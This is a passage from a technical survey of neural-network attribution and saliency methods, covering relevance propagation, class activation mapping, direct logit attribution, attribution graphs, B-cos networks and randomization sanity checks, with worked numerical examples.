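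*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed that such rules can produce nearly the same map for every class. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the left and right units hold 60% and 40% of it after one layer, 52% and 48% after two, and 50.016% and 49.984% after five. If it starts on the right, the shares are swapped. After five layers, the shares barely depend on where the relevance started, even though the total hasn't changed.

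Each backward step of the z⁺ rule multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The final layers, which distinguish the classes, can then change only the overall scale of the map. Heat maps don't show this change because people normalise the scores before displaying them.

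Sixt and colleagues tested this on a small network and two large image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They started the backward pass from random relevance vectors and measured how closely the resulting vectors aligned on the way to the input. All the modified rules they tested except DeepLIFT converged to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, though LRP with α = 5 converged less strongly on VGG-16. Epsilon-LRP without its ε term, which is gradient times input in these networks, did not converge. On VGG-16, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in one photograph were almost indistinguishable. PatternAttribution, which had resisted the artificial cat in Kindermans and colleagues' experiment, also converged, but more slowly.

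Negative contributions prevent the collapse because they preserve differences from layer to layer. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, and it converged too when Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing. Large values of α and β also kept LRP from converging, but made the maps noisy. A popular compromise uses the unmodified rule in the final dense layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, this made the maps depend on the class, but mostly by changing the brightness of regions, not their fine detail. It did not solve the problem on ResNet-50.

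Some applications can tolerate this. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features can be predictive and the image contains little conflicting evidence. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends these maps more broadly, arguing that they represent the input information a network uses rather than a score for each input. That may explain why the maps can be useful, but it means the scores can't be interpreted as contributions to a particular class.

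### Relevance propagation in transformers

Language models are mostly transformers, which combine information from different tokens (words or pieces of words) through attention. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It compares queries with keys to obtain the attention weights, then uses them to average the values:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), then O = AV,

where Q, K and V hold the query, key and value vectors, d is the length of a query, and O is the result. Since the input determines both A and V, LRP needs a rule for dividing relevance between two factors of a product.

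CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. This preserves the total relevance, but a word that matters only because it directs attention to another word receives none. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations also omitted LRP's rules from the feed-forward blocks between the attention layers. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP, which gives half the relevance to the attention weights and half to the values. The attention half continues through the softmax and is then divided equally between queries and keys.

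*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal division makes the result depend on the order of multiplication. For x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24. Equal division assigns 12 to x₃ and 6 to each of the others if the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, but 12 to x₁ and 6 to each of the others if it computes x₁(x₂x₃). Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give each feature 8 in both cases.

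The softmax causes a separate difficulty. Writing Z for the numbers that enter the softmax, You and colleagues give AttnLRP's rule for one row of attention weights as

R(Zᵢ) = Zᵢ(R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ Σₖ R(Aₖ)).

They describe the rules as conserving relevance, but this one does not always conserve it. For example, if two tokens both have Z = 1, each has an attention weight of ½. Incoming relevances of 3 and 1 then become 1 and −1, so the total falls from 4 to 0.

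You et al. compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP scores with the effect of removing one feature at a time, using the language model BERT on two sets of film reviews. CP-LRP's scores correlated better with the removal effects, and treating attention weights as constant helped most in the middle and late layers. AttnLRP did better in earlier tests that inserted or deleted many features in order of their scores. Neither result shows which version divides contributions correctly. If either of two words is enough for a prediction, removing just one has no effect, so a method can match the effects of single removals perfectly and still give both words a score of zero.

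Newer work builds on AttnLRP. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds relevance for each token's position, which a transformer needs to distinguish word orders. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the method as the input multiplied by a gradient modified at the nonlinearities, attention layers and normalisation layers, which is again the form that Ancona and colleagues described. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP to score tokens in models that process images and text. It argues that LRP preserves relevance through depth, whereas gradients may shrink or explode. Preserving the total is useful in a deep model, but the z⁺ rule also does this and still loses information about the class.

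*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which applies LRP to the graph of operations that standard software records when a model runs, so developers don't have to write new rules for each architecture. But if such a tool splits each product's relevance equally between its factors, its map may depend on the order in which a programmer wrote the multiplications.

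## Where inside a deep network is weight times activation still exact?

Most classifiers end in a linear layer. If hidden feature k has activation aₖ in the last hidden layer and weight wₖ for a class, then wₖaₖ is the feature's exact contribution to the class score against a zero baseline, as in a linear classifier. The nonlinear steps that make input contributions ambiguous all come earlier, when the network computes the activations.

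However, weight times activation explains the score in terms of hidden features, which themselves need explaining. If hidden feature 212 supplies 6 of the 8 points for "dog", a developer still has to find out what makes feature 212 active. The feature may also be a suppressor, or add the same 6 points to every class.

The split is more informative in two kinds of network. In image networks, the last hidden features often still have positions on a grid, so their contributions form a map. In language models, the last hidden vector is a sum of vectors from earlier parts of the network, so each part has its own contribution.

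### Class activation mapping

A convolutional network turns an image into channels. Each channel is a small grid of activations that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Many networks then average each channel over the grid, a step called global average pooling, and pass the averages to the final linear layer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, pointed out that the averaging and the weighting can happen in either order. With Aₖ(p) for the activation of channel k at position p, N for the number of positions and no bias,

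z = Σₖ wₖ · (1/N) Σₚ Aₖ(p) = (1/N) Σₚ Σₖ wₖAₖ(p).

The inner sum on the right, Σₖ wₖAₖ(p), is the class activation map, or CAM. Suppose a network has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, with weights of 3 and −1 for the class "dog".

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | CAM | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Top right | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | −4 | −1 |
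| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 |

Both channels average 2, so the score is 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4, which is also the sum of the last column. Intervening on the hidden layer confirms each entry. For example, setting both top-left activations to zero lowers the score from 4 to 1.

Zhou and colleagues had to replace the final dense layers of some standard networks with pooling and retrain the networks, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. When they used their maps to locate objects in ImageNet photographs, the error rate was 37.1%, compared with 46.4% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues.

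### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Grad-CAM extends the idea to convolutional networks that end differently, without retraining. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation in a convolutional layer, and average it over the grid to get one weight per channel:

αₖ = (1/N) Σₚ ∂z/∂Aₖ(p).

The map is then ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(p)). The ReLU keeps only evidence for the class.

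In the example above, the gradient is 3/4 everywhere in channel 1 and −1/4 everywhere in channel 2, so averaging changes nothing. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map equals the last column of the table. This is CAM divided by 4, and the factor of 4 disappears when a program rescales the map for display. After the ReLU, the −1 at the bottom left becomes 0 and the entries add up to 5 instead of 4.

The two methods agree whenever global average pooling and one linear layer follow the chosen layer, as in the standard ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet architectures. In other networks, the gradient can differ from position to position, and averaging discards those differences. Bau writes that only good results in practice justify the averaging step.

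Draelos and Carin (2020) show what can go wrong in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Suppose the final layer has a separate weight for every position, and the weights for the bottom row are zero. With one channel, the result could be as follows.

| Position | Activation | Weight | Weight times activation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
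| Top left | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The score is 2, and all of it comes from the top left. Grad-CAM replaces the four weights with their average of ½, so its highest value is at the bottom right, where the activation has no effect on the score.

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels. This is gradient times input, applied to a hidden layer. If only one linear layer follows, the gradient is that layer's weights, and HiResCAM splits the score exactly, apart from the bias. If more layers follow, it has the same weaknesses as gradient times input.

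On two networks that end in a single dense layer without pooling, Grad-CAM's average distance from the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was 0 because, by the proof, its map equals the true contributions. Although Grad-CAM was less faithful, its maps overlapped slightly better with the outlines of objects, and most people who compared the maps found Grad-CAM's more focused on the named object.

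Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network with some weights of the first dense layer fixed at zero, so that the bottom 24% of the image cannot affect the output. The network still placed the correct class among its top five 87% of the time. They then gave it pictures of two animals of the same kind, one above the other, with the lower animal mostly or wholly in the unused strip. The part of the Grad-CAM map in that strip was about 22% as large as the whole map, measured by the root of the summed squares. Six other methods in the same family also highlighted the strip. HiResCAM scored 0 because the gradient is zero wherever the weights are zero.

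### Enlarging a coarse map

Stretching a grid of exact contributions over the photograph does not give exact contributions for individual pixels. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 positions, so most of the photograph's roughly 50,000 pixel values are interpolated from 196 numbers.

Stretching the map over the image also assumes that each position stands for the patch of image beneath it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated how much of the image can influence one position. In ResNet-50, neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart, but each depends on a square 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the usual input image. Pixels near the centre of the square have more influence, because more paths lead from them to the activation, but a high value over a dog's head still does not prove that the evidence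 came from the head.

In HiResCAM's map for the network with the unused strip, the nonzero weights cover only the top 5 of 14 rows, but activations in those rows depend on pixels much further down. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues enlarged the map, the bottom 61% of the image was blank, although only 24% of the image could not affect the output. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) proposes spreading each value over the image in a bell shape that matches the region of influence. This is more realistic than interpolation, but it still doesn't show where in that region the evidence came from.

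Small objects cause a further difficulty. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) reason that a map's peak falls at the centre of a grid cell, so an object narrower than two cells may have no peak inside it, however good the weights are. They predicted that objects covering fewer than about four cells would need an extra map from an earlier layer with a finer grid. In tests on photographs and brain scans, the extra map began to help at 3.3 to 4.5 cells. It raised the share of peaks that landed on the object by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

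Weight times activation is no longer exact on the finer grid of an earlier layer, because more nonlinear layers lie between that grid and the class score. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) found that features closer to the input differ less between classes. They attribute Grad-CAM's poor maps at early layers to its averaging of the gradient across positions, which removes the class information the gradient holds at particular positions.

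Better localisation can also come from a less accurate account of the network. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues kept only the few strongest patterns in the gradient at a single layer, discarding much of it. The strongest pattern alone held about a third of the gradient's total squared size. On brain scans, the resulting maps were 2.19 times as concentrated on tumours as a uniform map, compared with 2.02 for HiResCAM, which uses the full gradient, and 1.65 for Grad-CAM.

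### Direct logit attribution

A language model computes a logit for every token it might produce next. In a transformer, each position in the text has a vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer adds the outputs of several attention heads, which have their own queries, keys and values, and then the output of a feed-forward block, or MLP. The final vector is therefore a sum,

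r = embedding + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLPs.

To compute each token's logit, the model normalizes r and takes the dot product of the result with that token's weights. The usual normalization, LayerNorm, subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation σ, and applies a fixed scale and shift. Only the division is nonlinear, because σ depends on r. Direct logit attribution fixes σ at its value for this text. A component with output c then contributes u·c/σ to the logit, where u combines the token's weights with the mean subtraction and scaling. These contributions plus a constant add up to the logit exactly.

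However, they do not give the exact effect of removing a component, because removal changes σ. In a simplified example, normalization divides a vector by its length. One head writes (3, 0), another writes (0, 4), and the token's weights are (1, 0). The sum is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the logit is 3/5 = 0.6. Direct logit attribution gives 0.6 to the first head and 0 to the second. But without the second head, the normalized vector would be (1, 0) and the logit would be 1, so the second head was lowering the logit by 0.4.

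Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured this error in GPT-2 Small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). For each attention head, on 1,000 texts, they subtracted the head's output from the final vector, recomputed the normalization, and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. Direct logit attribution differed from this change by 49% of the change's average size (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

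They then replaced σ throughout the network with fixed numbers, one normalization layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. This made the error exactly zero. Prediction became only slightly worse on most text, but on one dataset the largest model, GPT-2 XL, was extremely overconfident on a few sequences, which raised its average loss from about 2.4 to 130. Baroni and colleagues also advise caution in using the modified models as stand-ins for the originals.

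*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ignores the final normalization's effect on the direct path instead of freezing its scale. This approximation is rougher, and the paper reports that it biases the scores of heads in early layers. To check which heads matter, the paper replaces the outputs of the highest-scoring ones with their averages and measures how well the model still retrieves information from a long text.

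### What the direct path leaves out

Even when normalization introduces no error, direct logit attribution measures only what a component adds directly to the final vector. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, study a case in which much of the important computation affects the answer indirectly. They gave language models of three to four billion parameters a list of sentences labelled with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, followed by a sentence to label. The direct contributions of all heads and MLPs summed to within 0.05 of the answer's logit.

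No single head contributed more than 0.2, so a lead of 1.3 for the correct label needed at least seven heads. Some heads contributed against the most recent label in the list. When Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of about two dozen such heads with their averages, the correct label's lead nearly tripled, but the models became biased towards the most recent label.

About twenty other heads, in the middle layers, recorded the class of each example sentence at the position of its label, earlier in the text. Later heads, at the end of the prompt, attended to the labels whose recorded class matched the new sentence and copied them. The recording affects the answer only through those later heads, so it makes no direct contribution.

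Gao and Gao used activation patching. They took two prompts that differed in only one part, copied selected activations from one run into the other, and measured how the answer changed. Replacing an example sentence with one of the opposite class lowered the correct label's lead by 2.87. Copying only the later layers' attention keys at the label positions reproduced 2.35 of that drop.

### Attribution patching

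Activation patching measures an intervention directly, but it needs a separate run for every activation or group of activations that someone wants to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass. If a is an activation in the run being changed, a′ is its value for the other prompt, and m is the output of interest, the estimate is

(a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a.

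This is gradient times input, with a hidden activation as the input and its value on the other prompt as the baseline. It is exact only if the rest of the network is linear between the activation's values on the two prompts.

Suppose the rest of the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a), which is flat above a = 1, and that a is 0 for one prompt and 2 for the other. Copying the 2 into the first run raises the output by 1, but attribution patching predicts a rise of 2 because the gradient at a = 0 is 1. Copying the 0 into the second run lowers the output by 1, but attribution patching predicts no change because the gradient at a = 2 is 0.

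Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm did not significantly improve the accuracy of attribution patching, although researchers had expected LayerNorm to be an important source of error here too. This suggests that attention and the MLPs cause most of the error. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that the method can miss important components when attention is saturated or when positive and negative effects cancel. Recomputing the attention weights after the change, instead of using their gradient, helps with saturation. Attribution patching works best for narrowing a long list of components to a few that researchers then test with actual patching.

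### Attribution graphs

Direct logit attribution splits a logit among heads and MLPs, which may each do several unrelated things. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which use smaller units and also trace indirect effects. The researchers first train a replacement for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It reproduces the MLPs' outputs using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as references to Texas.

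For a given prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values in the original model and add correction terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The resulting model gives the same output as the original on that prompt, and every path from one feature to the next is linear. If a source feature has activation a, and the linear path from it to a target feature has total weight w, the link between them has strength a·w. A feature's input before the nonlinearity is the sum of the strengths of all the links into it, including those from the tokens and the correction terms, plus a constant bias.

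This makes each link an exact weight times activation, but in a model built for one prompt. The graph may not show how the original model would respond to a change, because a change there would also alter the attention patterns and could switch features on or off. The researchers therefore test their graphs on the original model. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the original model answered Sacramento.

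Without the correction terms and frozen values, a replacement using the best transcoder for an 18-layer model gave the same most likely token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. The researchers also wrote that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because attention is frozen, the original graphs show what information an attention head moves, but not why it attends where it does. This is a particular limitation for tasks like Gao and Gao's, where the answer depends on which labels the heads attend to. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the method by splitting attention scores into products of features at the two positions.

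### Networks built to be split

Another approach is to design the network so that an exact split reaches all the way back to the pixels. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced B-cos networks in 2022 for this purpose. A B-cos unit has a weight vector w of length 1 and computes

(w·x) · |cos(x, w)|^(B−1),

where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, and B is a number above 1, such as 2. The second factor shrinks the output unless the input points in nearly the same direction as w, or the exact opposite one. For any given input, this factor is just a number, so the unit multiplies x by fixed weights. Stacking such layers without biases gives an output of W(x)x, where the matrix W(x) depends on the input. Multiplying its entries by the pixel values splits each class score exactly, again apart from any constant added at the end.

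A ReLU network without biases also has effective weights that give an exact sum, but training a B-cos network favours weights that line up with the patterns in the input, so its maps look much cleaner than ordinary gradient maps. Böhle and colleagues reported that B-cos networks were about as accurate on ImageNet as standard networks. They tested the maps by placing images of different classes in a grid and measuring how much of each class's positive contribution fell on the image of that class.

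The scores add up exactly to the output, but removing a feature can still change the output by a different amount than its score. For example, a B-cos unit with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6, so it outputs 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The B-cos split gives 1.8 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Gradient times input, which accounts for how the cosine changes, gives about 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1.8, which matches its B-cos score. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output by 1.2, which is close to its gradient-times-input score of −1.15 and far from its B-cos score of 0.

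## Do saliency maps reflect what the model has learned?

A network's weights hold everything it has learned from training. Replacing them with random numbers leaves the network unable to classify anything, so a map that explains its decisions should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and some popular methods failed them. Later work has disputed what such a failure means.

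### Random weights and random labels

The first test compares a trained network's saliency map for an image with the map for the same image after some or all of the network's weights are randomized. In the main version, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the layers cumulatively from output to input, computing a new map after each one. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

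The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Shuffling removes the relationship between images and labels, so the network can only guess on new images, and its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. For example, if shuffling the diagnoses for a set of CT scans left a map unchanged, the map could not have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

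They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, in 17 stages. For both tests they also used small convolutional and fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. They compared maps by Spearman rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels, using both signed scores and absolute values. For photographs they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures, and a measure based on the directions of edges. Comparing gradient maps with random noise gave values close to zero on all the measures.

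One of the methods, guided backpropagation, combines the two backward rules described earlier. It passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the unit was on, as the gradient does, and only if the signal is positive, as the deconvolutional network does.

| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Map changed | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map changed and became more fragmented |
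| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changed | Map changed but still covered most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs changed, outline remained | Signs changed, outline remained |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also hardly changed when the network's weights changed. Guided backpropagation gave almost identical maps for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and for a copy with random weights. A developer looking for faults in the trained network would therefore have seen nearly the same maps from an untrained one. These maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data.

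Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail the tests are unsuitable for tasks that depend on the model, such as debugging. They did not present the tests as a judgment of existing methods, and Sarpong and Commey add that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative.

### Why the outline survives

Gradient times input and integrated gradients give a mixed result because they multiply by the input. In a network with random weights, the gradient at pixel i is in effect a random number gᵢ that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The average size of the score is then

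average of |xᵢgᵢ| = |xᵢ| · average of |gᵢ|.

If the gradients are about equally large everywhere, the average size of a score is proportional to the pixel's value. A black pixel always scores 0, and the score of a pixel with a value of 1 is on average five times as large in absolute value as that of a pixel with a value of 0.2. A map of the absolute values is therefore a speckled copy of the image. The signs are random, however, and the rank correlation computed on signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomized the top layers.

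The same thing happens in a linear classifier, where the scores are exact. The outline comes from the input and the baseline, and only the signs and relative sizes of the scores within it depend on the weights.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) proposes comparing each pixel's scores across all classes and setting its score for the chosen class to zero if another class has a stronger score of the same sign. With this change, gradient times input and LRP passed the sanity checks. In a random network, the remaining pixels are presumably scattered, which would break up the outline, so passing does not prove that the remaining scores are more accurate.

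Convolution can also produce outlines in a gradient map, even when the gradient isn't multiplied by the input. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one small filter across an image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. In a simpler version, each unit looks at two neighbouring pixels in a row and computes ReLU(2xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁). If the row is 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, every unit is on except the one at the edge, where the value before the ReLU is 2 − 3 = −1. The gradient at the middle four pixels is 1, −1, 2 and 1, so the two pixels beside the edge stand out. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they did not prove it, and the raw gradient of Inception v3 changed when they randomized the weights.

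### How guided backpropagation recovers the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation can approximately reproduce the input image even when the network has learned nothing. This happens in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters, and the map is approximately the same for every class.

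A two-pixel patch shows the mechanism. Suppose the patch is (1, 0) and the layer has many copies of four filters, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), each copy with a random output weight. Only the first two filters respond to the patch. Guided backpropagation keeps the copies of these two that have positive output weights and adds them up. With many copies, the second entries cancel, so the sum is a multiple of the patch.

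The raw gradient also uses only the filters that respond, but it keeps output weights of both signs. These average to zero, so the map is noise. The deconvolutional network keeps only positive signals but ignores which filters responded, so the four filters add up to (0, 0) apart from noise. Nie and colleagues show that max pooling largely restores the selection of responding filters, because the largest activation in a neighbourhood usually comes from a filter that responded. The deconvolutional network then recovers the image too, with some odd textures.

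Recovering the picture takes more filters as the patches get larger, so the small patches of convolutional networks are important. In the experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters reproduced the picture better than a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden units.

Training somewhat changes the maps that guided backpropagation produces. In VGG-16 with random weights, the map reproduced fine detail across the photograph. With trained weights, it left out plain background, because the trained convolutional layers respond to edges and other patterns and filter out patches that lack them. Randomizing only the top dense layers barely changed the map. The map therefore depends on what the convolutional layers have learned to detect, which is more than "image recovery" suggests, but very little on how the network uses those patterns to choose a class.

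Two further experiments support this. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes over 10,000 photographs, and the maps differed much more with the raw gradient than with guided backpropagation. They also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map looked the same, so it would not have helped anyone find out why the network made the mistake.

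### Signs and shared zeros

The dispute over integrated gradients began before *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* appeared. Four of that paper's authors had reported in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), that random and trained networks gave similar maps. Sundararajan, a co-inventor of integrated gradients, and Taly replied in *A Note about* (2018) that the result for that method came from two choices in the analysis.

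One choice was to include pixels that cannot receive a score. About 80% of the pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are black, and with a black baseline they score zero for any network. Two maps that share so many zeros will have nearly the same ranking even if their other scores are unrelated. If a fraction p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and independent, the rank correlation is about

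3p / (3p + (1 − p)²).

This is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are.

When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the pixels that were not black, the correlation dropped sharply after they randomized the output layer, but it levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying the images by random numbers gave nearly the same correlation, 0.42, so the remaining correlation came from the input multiplier. When they kept the signs of the scores instead of taking absolute values, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

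They also point out that normalising a map for display hides the total of its scores, which approached zero as they randomised the network. Someone who saw the total would notice that the network no longer recognised the digit.

Adebayo and colleagues accepted part of this reply. In their full paper, they report rank correlations with and without signs. They object to integrated gradients because a viewer could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a genuine explanation, since the digit is still clearly visible. Sundararajan and Taly agree that the display of attributions needs more work. They successfully defend the signed numbers, but their argument does little to keep people from being misled by a normalised map of absolute values.

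### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the correct maps for a random network and a trained one may be similar. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. If a random network responds mostly to the strokes, correct maps for both networks would highlight the digit. The similarity would then be due to the task and would not show that the method ignores the model.

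They express this as a problem of confounding. The task determines what the trained model learns, and also which images the researcher uses to test the maps. To isolate the effect of the model, they average over the tasks t from which an image x could have come:

Λ(x) = Σₜ P(t | x) · (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)),

where S is the saliency map, Mₜ the model trained on task t, and M′ a random model. They then constructed tasks in which the two models should rely on different parts of the picture.

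In one task, a network learned to detect whether the bottom half of a digit had been deleted. For an intact digit, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. In another task, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99% accuracy. Both the raw gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object the network had to name. In the last task, each image combined two small photographs, and a network learned to classify only the one that belonged to a particular group. When the image showed an espresso from that group next to a baboon, both methods highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon.

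This refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. It is compatible with the findings of Nie and colleagues, because a network whose task does not require recognising baboons can learn to filter them out for every class. A map that is the same for all classes can therefore still omit the baboon. Such a map would be less useful if the network recognises both objects and someone wants to know which one supports a particular class.

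Averaging over tasks also doesn't match the situation of a developer, who has one model trained on one task. If a method gives the same map for that model and a random one, the map may be correct, but it is not evidence of what the model learned. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the revised test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tested pass it.

Results also differ between kinds of data. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that the conclusions for images do not transfer directly to text. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports that integrated gradients and gradient times input did fairly well under randomization in a weather-forecasting model.

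### Noise and similarity scores

Many researchers use the weight test to rank methods, treating the map that changes most as the best. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that such a ranking rewards noise. One factor in SSIM is

(2·cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C),

where A and B are matching patches of the two maps and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the model and drew fresh random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Raw gradients of deep networks already resemble noise, which helps them here. On a different test, in which Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring patches of an image and measured the drop in the output, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better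 than the gradient methods.

They also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no upper layer can respond to it, so its score should stay near zero. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least ten times as large, and a unit combines them with random weights. When the larger group's contribution is positive, the smaller group's exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. In ResNet-34, a residual network, randomizing a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with their old values, so the explanation could be expected to stay similar.

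This argument is strongest for partial randomization. Once every layer is random, no learned features remain, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation still gave almost the same map as it did for the trained network. Binder and colleagues accept the test's basic principle but recommend using the test only to detect whether randomization has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

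The same argument applies to newer results such as *FedXCrop* (2026), which ran the randomization test on a crop-disease classifier using 40 images. After the final classifier layer was randomized, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when the randomization reached earlier blocks. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test because its maps follow low-level image structure. That may be right, but even a faithful map would have stayed partly the same, because the lower layers were still trained. Grad-CAM also has a built-in advantage at this stage because it weights its channels by the gradient from the layers above, including the randomized one.

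The choice of similarity measure can reverse the result of a randomization test. For example, two maps with scores of 10, 11, 12 and 12, 11, 10 rank the features in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99 because all the scores are positive and about the same size. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that the map built into an image model kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomization, although the overlap between the highest-scoring tenth of patches was only 10.9%, about what chance would give. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of objections by Binder and colleagues, and reports rank correlation and similarity of edge directions.

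In 2024, Hedström and colleagues proposed two revisions of the test. One averages maps over many slightly perturbed copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The other measures how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random, rather than comparing two maps. Both revisions address the scoring problem, but they don't show whether a map that depends on the weights highlights the right features.

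### Do large gradients mark useful pixels?

Raw gradients pass the randomization tests, so they depend on the model. But a map can depend on the model without showing which parts of the image the model used as evidence. People can also alter saliency maps substantially while leaving a model's predictions almost the same.

The retraining test of Shah and colleagues, described earlier, addresses this problem. They trained one network on only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients and another on only the k% with the smallest, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking of pixels gives a difference of zero on average, and a useful one should give a positive difference. Retraining matters because the original network was not trained on images with most of their pixels missing and might fail on them for that reason alone.

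Gradients from small fully connected networks gave positive differences at every k on photographs of house numbers, but on pictures of clothing they mostly did no better than a random ranking or a linear model, whose ranking is the same for every image. For the residual networks mentioned earlier, the difference was even negative at low k. Adversarially trained networks did better, beating the standard networks by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points on the house numbers at k = 10.

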